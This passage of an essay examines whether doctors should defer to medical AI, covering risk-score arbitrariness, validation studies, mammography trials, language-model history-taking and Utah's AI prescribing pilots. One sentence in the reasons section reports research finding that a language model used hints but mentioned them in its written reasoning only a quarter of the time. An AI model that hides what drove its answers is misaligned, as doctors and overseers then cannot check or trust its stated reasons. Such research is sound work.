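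The problem may be milder elsewhere. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) found that similarly accurate models of prisoners' risk of reoffending agreed much more than in the theoretical worst case. They propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the models predicts, but doing the same for a patient who may have a clot would be dangerous.

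These studies show that a model's predicted risk for one patient can depend on choices that have nothing to do with the patient, even when those choices hardly affect the model's average accuracy. A hospital that reports only the AUC will not notice this dependence. None of the studies reveals any patient's true risk.

### When a doctor should overrule the score

Doctors would not usually do better by trusting their own judgement instead. In 1954 Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with statistical ones, and the statistical method did as well or better in nearly all of them. William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies in 2000 and found that statistical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it was substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies, while clinicians were substantially better in 6 to 16%. One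 reason is that a formula gives the same answer to the same facts every time, which a tired doctor may not do.

The single-case problem is no reason to prefer a doctor's hunch to a predicted risk, because the hunch also comes from experience with other patients. The doctor has seen fewer patients than a large dataset includes and may never have learned what happened to many of them. Hardly any doctors write down their hunches and check their calibration.

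If a score classifies 80% of patients correctly and a doctor overrules it in 100 cases chosen no better than at random, the doctor will correct about 20 errors and make about 80 new ones. Overruling the score reduces errors only if the score is wrong in more than half of the cases the doctor picks. That threshold is lower when missing a disease is much worse than a false alarm, but the doctor still needs grounds for thinking that this patient is an exception.

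Meehl gave the classic example of good grounds for ignoring a formula's prediction. A formula may predict that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl warned in 1989 that clinicians who are free to decide when to ignore a formula see too many such exceptions.

Gill, Sabin and Schmid (2005) describe a real exception in *Why clinicians are natural bayesians*. A semiconscious child at a rural clinic in Ethiopia was breathing fast but had no fever. Under the clinic's algorithm, a checklist based on a few main symptoms, the diagnosis was pneumonia and the treatment was antibiotics. The visiting doctors saw severe anaemia and a swollen spleen, treated the child for malaria, and took him to a hospital, where a blood test confirmed malaria. Like the blood test in the invented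 example, the anaemia and swollen spleen strongly suggested another disease, and the checklist's diagnosis was not based on them. This single case does not show how often such overrides succeed.

To override a prediction well, a doctor must judge how much a new fact should change an opinion. Liam McCoy and colleagues tested this skill in language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in *Assessment of Large Language Models in Clinical Reasoning* (2025). Each question describes a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then adds a new fact. The model rates how strongly the fact counts for or against that diagnosis or treatment, on a scale from −2 to +2. An answer earns more credit if more members of an expert panel chose it.

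OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the ten models, with about 68% on 750 questions. The models often did as well as medical students but not as well as senior residents or attending physicians. They gave extreme answers too often and too rarely answered that the new fact changed nothing. Much stronger models have come out since, so the scores are a poor guide to what AI can do now. The test also measures average agreement with a panel and includes no patient outcomes, so it can't show whether the panel was right about any particular patient.

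### Evidence from other hospitals and from a trial

A risk score deserves deference only where it works, and a model that does well in one hospital may do badly in another. Researchers check this by external validation, testing the model on patients from places or periods its developers did not use. Hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hekler and Buettner (2026), in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, list it as deployed but contested, citing poor external validity and too many alerts.

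Andrew Wong and colleagues tested an early version of the model in 2021 on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They found an AUC of 0.63, whereas the developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. These results describe a group at one hospital, but they matter for each patient there because the absence of an alert was little reassurance.

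A better model can need adjustment too. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's mammography system on 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services. The system caught 54.1% of the cancers that came to light over 39 months, and the first human reader caught 43.7%, with slightly fewer false alarms. When the researchers then ran the system live at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, they had to reset the threshold because the new data differed so much from the old that the same score could mean a different risk at a different site.

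Upshur asked in 2019 for evidence that patients are better off, and neither kind of test provides it. A large Swedish trial comes close for breast cancer screening. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software sent low-risk and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and gave the radiologists decision support. Radiologists in the AI arm found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard arm, with 44.2% less reading work and no significant increase in false positives.

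Finding more cancers is the sort of proxy that Upshur distrusted. The full results, which Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, are more informative because they include interval cancers, which screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening. The AI arm had 12% fewer of them. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial's main aim was to show that AI-supported reading was no worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives a specificity of 98.5% for both arms. The trial has not shown that fewer women die, but it is much better evidence than a comparison of AUCs.

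Such evidence is rare. Hekler and Buettner cite a review that found randomised trials for only 22 of 521 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration. It may also date quickly because software, unlike a drug, changes after its trial. The trial tested version 1.7 of a program called Transpara, but not version 2.1, which is probably better. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that version 2.1 gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7.

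The trial gives a woman good reason to accept AI-supported screening. Radiologists found about one extra cancer for every 700 women in the AI arm, though she can't know whether she would be that one woman. A low score would not rule out cancer. In the comparison of versions, only about 45% of interval cancers had received the top score from either version, so she should still see a doctor about a new lump even if her score is low.

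## Whether a model can take in a patient's story, give reasons and take responsibility

A woman who takes a new lump to her doctor brings information that no mammogram contains, such as when she noticed it, what she fears it is, and what treatment she would put up with. Upshur doubts that software can do the doctor's part in that conversation. He and Chin-Yee wrote that values and goals are hard to enter into quantitative models and that doctors owe patients an explanation. Upshur also wrote that machines cannot accept responsibility for a patient. Language models have weakened the objection about values and goals, but have had less effect on the objections about explanation and responsibility.

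### The patient's story

When Chin-Yee and Upshur published their briefing in 2020, most medical models worked from images or from tables of ages, diagnosis codes and test results. Those tables had no column for what matters most to the 88-year-old woman whose drug causes nausea, which is a last summer at home. She can now type that wish to a language model in her own words, and the model can use it when it compares treatments, so the objection is out of date as a claim about what can go into a model.

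Chin-Yee and Upshur also write that experienced clinicians know that new and relevant facts often come up when a doctor takes the time to collect a patient's history in person. Researchers can test whether software draws out such facts as well as doctors do.

Tao Tu and colleagues at Google tested a language model called AMIE in 2025. Actors playing patients in 159 invented cases held text conversations with AMIE and with 20 primary care doctors, without knowing which was which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate. Specialist doctors rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors on 25 of 26. The format favoured the software, since few doctors are used to interviewing patients by text. The actors also worked from scripts that already contained the important facts, while a real patient may not know which facts are important.

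Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of a medical problem and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to three language models from 2024, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who discussed the problem with the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than people who used any other source they liked. Part of the trouble was that users left out details, and the models often failed to get the full story from them.

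AMIE, a system built for interviewing, has since done better with real patients. In a study by Peter Brodeur and colleagues (2026), 100 adults at a Boston clinic had a text conversation with AMIE in the days before an urgent appointment. Supervisors watched live and never had to stop a conversation. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases. Assessors who did not know the source of each list and treatment plan rated AMIE's about as good overall as the doctors', but found the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. Every patient talked to AMIE, so the study cannot show whether this improved anyone's care.

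Better performance could therefore show that software can take a history, and may soon do so for common complaints. None of these studies tested whether a patient's values shaped the plan. Researchers could test this by asking patients some months later whether they got the treatment they wanted, and comparing those who had talked to a doctor with those who had talked to a model.

Such a trial would not address everything Chin-Yee and Upshur say about stories. They write that the amount of information matters less than human presence and an openness to discovering another person's experience, which they call the key to a therapeutic relationship. On this view, understanding an illness as the patient lives it takes more than processing her account. Upshur had similarly written in 2019 that chatbots will not be "fully embodied persons" in the foreseeable future, even if programmers get them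 to reflect empathy.

Plausibly, the claim is that a listener must be able to fall ill, be afraid, and care how things turn out. It can't be that the listener must have had the same experience as the patient, because a 35-year-old doctor has never been 88 and dying. A model's score on a history-taking test doesn't show whether it can fall ill, be afraid, or care.

Patients may not always need a human listener. If a model asks the woman the right questions, takes her nausea into account and suggests a plan that gets her home for the summer, she has most of what she came for. But if she also wants another person to know what she is facing, the model can't give her that, however good the conversation is. Other patients may prefer software for subjects they are reluctant to raise with a person. Studies could find out how many patients want a human listener, and for which conversations, even if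 they can't settle what understanding is.

### Reasons

Chin-Yee and Upshur think clinicians have a fundamental ethical responsibility to explain the reasons for their decisions. A doctor who relies on a black box, a model whose users cannot follow how it gets from input to output, seems unable to meet that responsibility.

The philosopher Alex John London answered this kind of worry in 2019. He pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that it remains uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors also adjust treatments for a patient's age or other illnesses using associations they may not be able to put into words, and an equally qualified colleague might adjust them differently. Explanations have even done harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much of the breast as possible, on the plausible theory that this would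 stop cancer from returning, and only a series of trials showed that the theory was false. London calls a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models "a lethal prejudice" and concludes that careful testing matters more than explanation.

Upshur should agree with much of this, since he too wants evidence of benefit before doctors adopt a tool. But London's drug examples concern mechanisms, and patients usually want a different kind of explanation. A doctor who cannot explain how lithium works can still tell a patient that he recommends it because she has had two manic episodes, trials found that it prevents relapses, and the main alternative has side effects she wants to avoid. If the second episode was really a reaction to steroids, she can correct him, whereas an output that reads "lithium, 87%" includes no reasons for her to correct.

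Looking inside a model can also reveal an error that measuring its accuracy would miss. London discusses a neural network, described by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives but rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. Hospitals typically sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, which kept their death rate down.

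Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of asthmatics die with intensive care, 15% would die without it, and 10% of other patients die. The model's prediction of 5% for asthmatics is then correct, but a hospital that used it to decide who could safely go home would send home the patients who most needed to stay. Further tests on the same kind of records would not expose the mistake, because the same habits of care shaped all of them. A trial of the model in use would expose it, but perhaps only after some patients had died. London can fairly reply that nobody had tested the model for that decision. But a model is reliable only for particular tasks, and knowing what it relies on helps doctors notice when the task has changed.

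Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens (2020) describe a doctor who is 80% confident that a patient has one skin disease, while a black-box algorithm reports a different one with similar confidence. She could ask a colleague who disagreed with her for his reasons, but she cannot get reasons from the algorithm. Because of this, and because such systems are often overconfident, Grote and Berens think she lacks proper grounds for deferring to it. They expect her to be tempted to defer anyway, because a doctor who ignored the algorithm and turned out to be wrong would look irresponsible.

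A track record could give her those grounds. Imagine that her hospital has checked 1,000 patients who each had one of the two diseases. The algorithm was right about 900, she was right about 800, and both were right about 750. They disagreed about 200 patients, and the algorithm was right about 150 of these. When they disagree, she should favour its answer by three to one, even though she doesn't know how the algorithm reached it. Grote and Berens accept something close to this, since they say the best decision rule would be clear if the doctor's and the algorithm's confidence were both accurate and well calibrated.

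The record does not show whether today's patient is one of the 50 she would be right about. If a colleague told her he had based his diagnosis on a dark patch, and she knew the patch was an old burn, she could discount the diagnosis at once.

Chin-Yee and Upshur value this sort of exchange, which they call reciprocity, a term they take from the Canadian physicist Ursula Franklin. Franklin described it as a give and take that responds to the situation and can change the assumptions people started with. She warned that technical arrangements usually reduce or eliminate it. In Chin-Yee and Upshur's example, a radiologist reports an unexpected finding. The doctor who ordered the scan tells the radiologist more about the patient, and the radiologist may then interpret the image differently. A program that returns only a probability does not allow this exchange.

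Language models restore some of it, because a doctor can tell one about the burn and get a revised diagnosis with reasons for the change. The doctor can't easily tell whether those reasons produced the diagnosis. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time. Later models may mention such hints more often, and doctors also give tidy reasons for decisions they made on instinct.

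A doctor can often check a reason without knowing whether it caused the answer. If the patch is a burn, a diagnosis that depends on it fails, whether a person or a machine proposed it. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* makes a related argument that explanations that only approximate what a black box does can make clinicians who work with AI more accurate and help them justify their decisions. An experiment could test whether they improve accuracy by giving explanations to half of a group of doctors and comparing the two halves' errors.

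Experiments cannot settle what doctors owe their patients. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, accept that doctors will be obliged to follow systems that outperform them, other things being equal. But they argue that following opaque systems conflicts with an ideal of medicine in which doctor and patient share information and deliberate together. Because they already assume that the systems are more accurate than any human expert, further gains in accuracy would not remove the conflict.

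Doctors can reduce this conflict without knowing how the model works internally. Grote and Berens discuss the ethicist Rosalind McDougall's concern that an algorithm may rank treatments by how long patients live when a patient would rather suffer less. If the doctor tells the 88-year-old woman that the software ranks treatments by survival at one year, she can see why it recommends the drug and why she might refuse it. This helps her decide more than a list of the network's weights would.

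Chin-Yee and Upshur address the argument that AI only replaces one black box, medical intuition, with another. They reply that the comparison is disputed and that human decision-makers are ultimately responsible for what they do, which nobody can yet say of AI. This reply changes the subject from explanation to responsibility. Being responsible for a hunch doesn't help a doctor explain it to the patient. If human intuition is better than an opaque machine in this respect, it is because the doctor is responsible for the decision.

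### Responsibility

In his 2019 briefing for family physicians, Upshur wrote that machines lack something essential to being a physician, "the willingness to accept responsibility for the care of another human". A doctor takes on this responsibility when accepting a patient, knowing that the diagnosis may be wrong and the treatment may fail. His argument that machines freeze, crash and can be turned off is weak, because doctors also fall ill and retire. His better argument is that doctors have a fiduciary responsibility, meaning a duty to put the patient's interests first. A court cannot order a program to pay damages, and a medical board cannot take away its licence.

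On 5 October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which software from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults who have not visited a doctor. Prices start at $4.99 a month, as Bruce reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the software works from images of the face and structured clinical data. It can choose only among preapproved topical treatments and does not cover severe acne.

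A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the software issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them daily. In the third stage, doctors review only a weekly sample. Nolla reports that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the software's recommendations in real cases. That figure doesn't measure whether patients' skin improved.

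The early stages can rule out frequent errors but not rare ones. If doctors found no serious error among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 patients without a serious error, the upper limit would be about 0.6%. That may be low enough for prescribing a mild cream. In the third stage, the reviewers will not see most errors. If they read one prescription in ten and the software makes 20 mistakes, they can expect to see two.

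Utah has made the company accountable for such mistakes. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service, and prohibits its terms of use from limiting its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the software's outputs. Nolla may not sell patients' data, and it must label any advertising. These rules partly serve the purpose of a doctor's fiduciary duty, because they limit how the company can profit at a patient's expense.

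The agreement also preserves the legal remedies of patients who suffer physical harm, except under laws that the state has waived for the pilot. That clause expressly leaves out the Division of Professional Licensing, which enforces Utah's licensing laws, so it protects a patient's right to sue more clearly than it protects the regulator's power to discipline. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state cannot waive federal requirements, and she asked whether the software is a medical device that needed federal review.

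An institution can thus accept responsibility in the sense of answering for harm. In some ways a company can answer for harm better than a doctor can, since it may have more money for compensation and can correct a fault for all its patients at once. Grote and Berens worry that when a developer, a hospital and a doctor all contribute to an error, none of them is fully to blame. Utah's agreement avoids much of this confusion by naming in advance who is responsible.

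Responsibility also requires the power to intervene, and Utah has had a dispute about who holds it. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked officials to immediately suspend an earlier pilot, in which software from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Officials refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), arguing that the pilot was operating safely because a doctor still reviewed every renewal before it reached a pharmacy.

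This is a good reason to continue the first stage, but it does not support the later ones, in which the software sends out renewals before any doctor has seen them. The officials also required that Doctronic show consistent safety before each step, that its software pass complex cases to a doctor, and that patients be able to ask for a human review at any time. The board is only advisory, so its members could not stop the pilot, and it would be unfair to blame them if it went wrong.

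Upshur's word "willingness" refers to something a contract does not cover. For example, a woman in the third stage of the acne pilot may react badly to a cream whose prescription was not in the weekly sample. The company has to answer for the harm, but no doctor has agreed to look after her, and perhaps nobody is wondering how she is. Nolla could fill much of this gap by giving each patient a named clinician to call. Many patients with mild acne would happily do without one in return for quick, cheap treatment, especially if they would otherwise get none. The 88-year-old woman has more to lose, because if her plan fails in July, she will need someone who has promised to rethink it with her.

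Better performance cannot settle this dispute, because even software that never made a mistake would not have accepted responsibility for anyone. Upshur's argument supports the view that somebody must be answerable for the patient and have enough time and authority to change the patient's care. A doctor who has to approve 300 prescriptions an hour does not meet that condition, even if the doctor signs every one. The argument does not establish that a doctor must make every decision. Machines already count blood cells, and doctors take responsibility for what they do with the counts.
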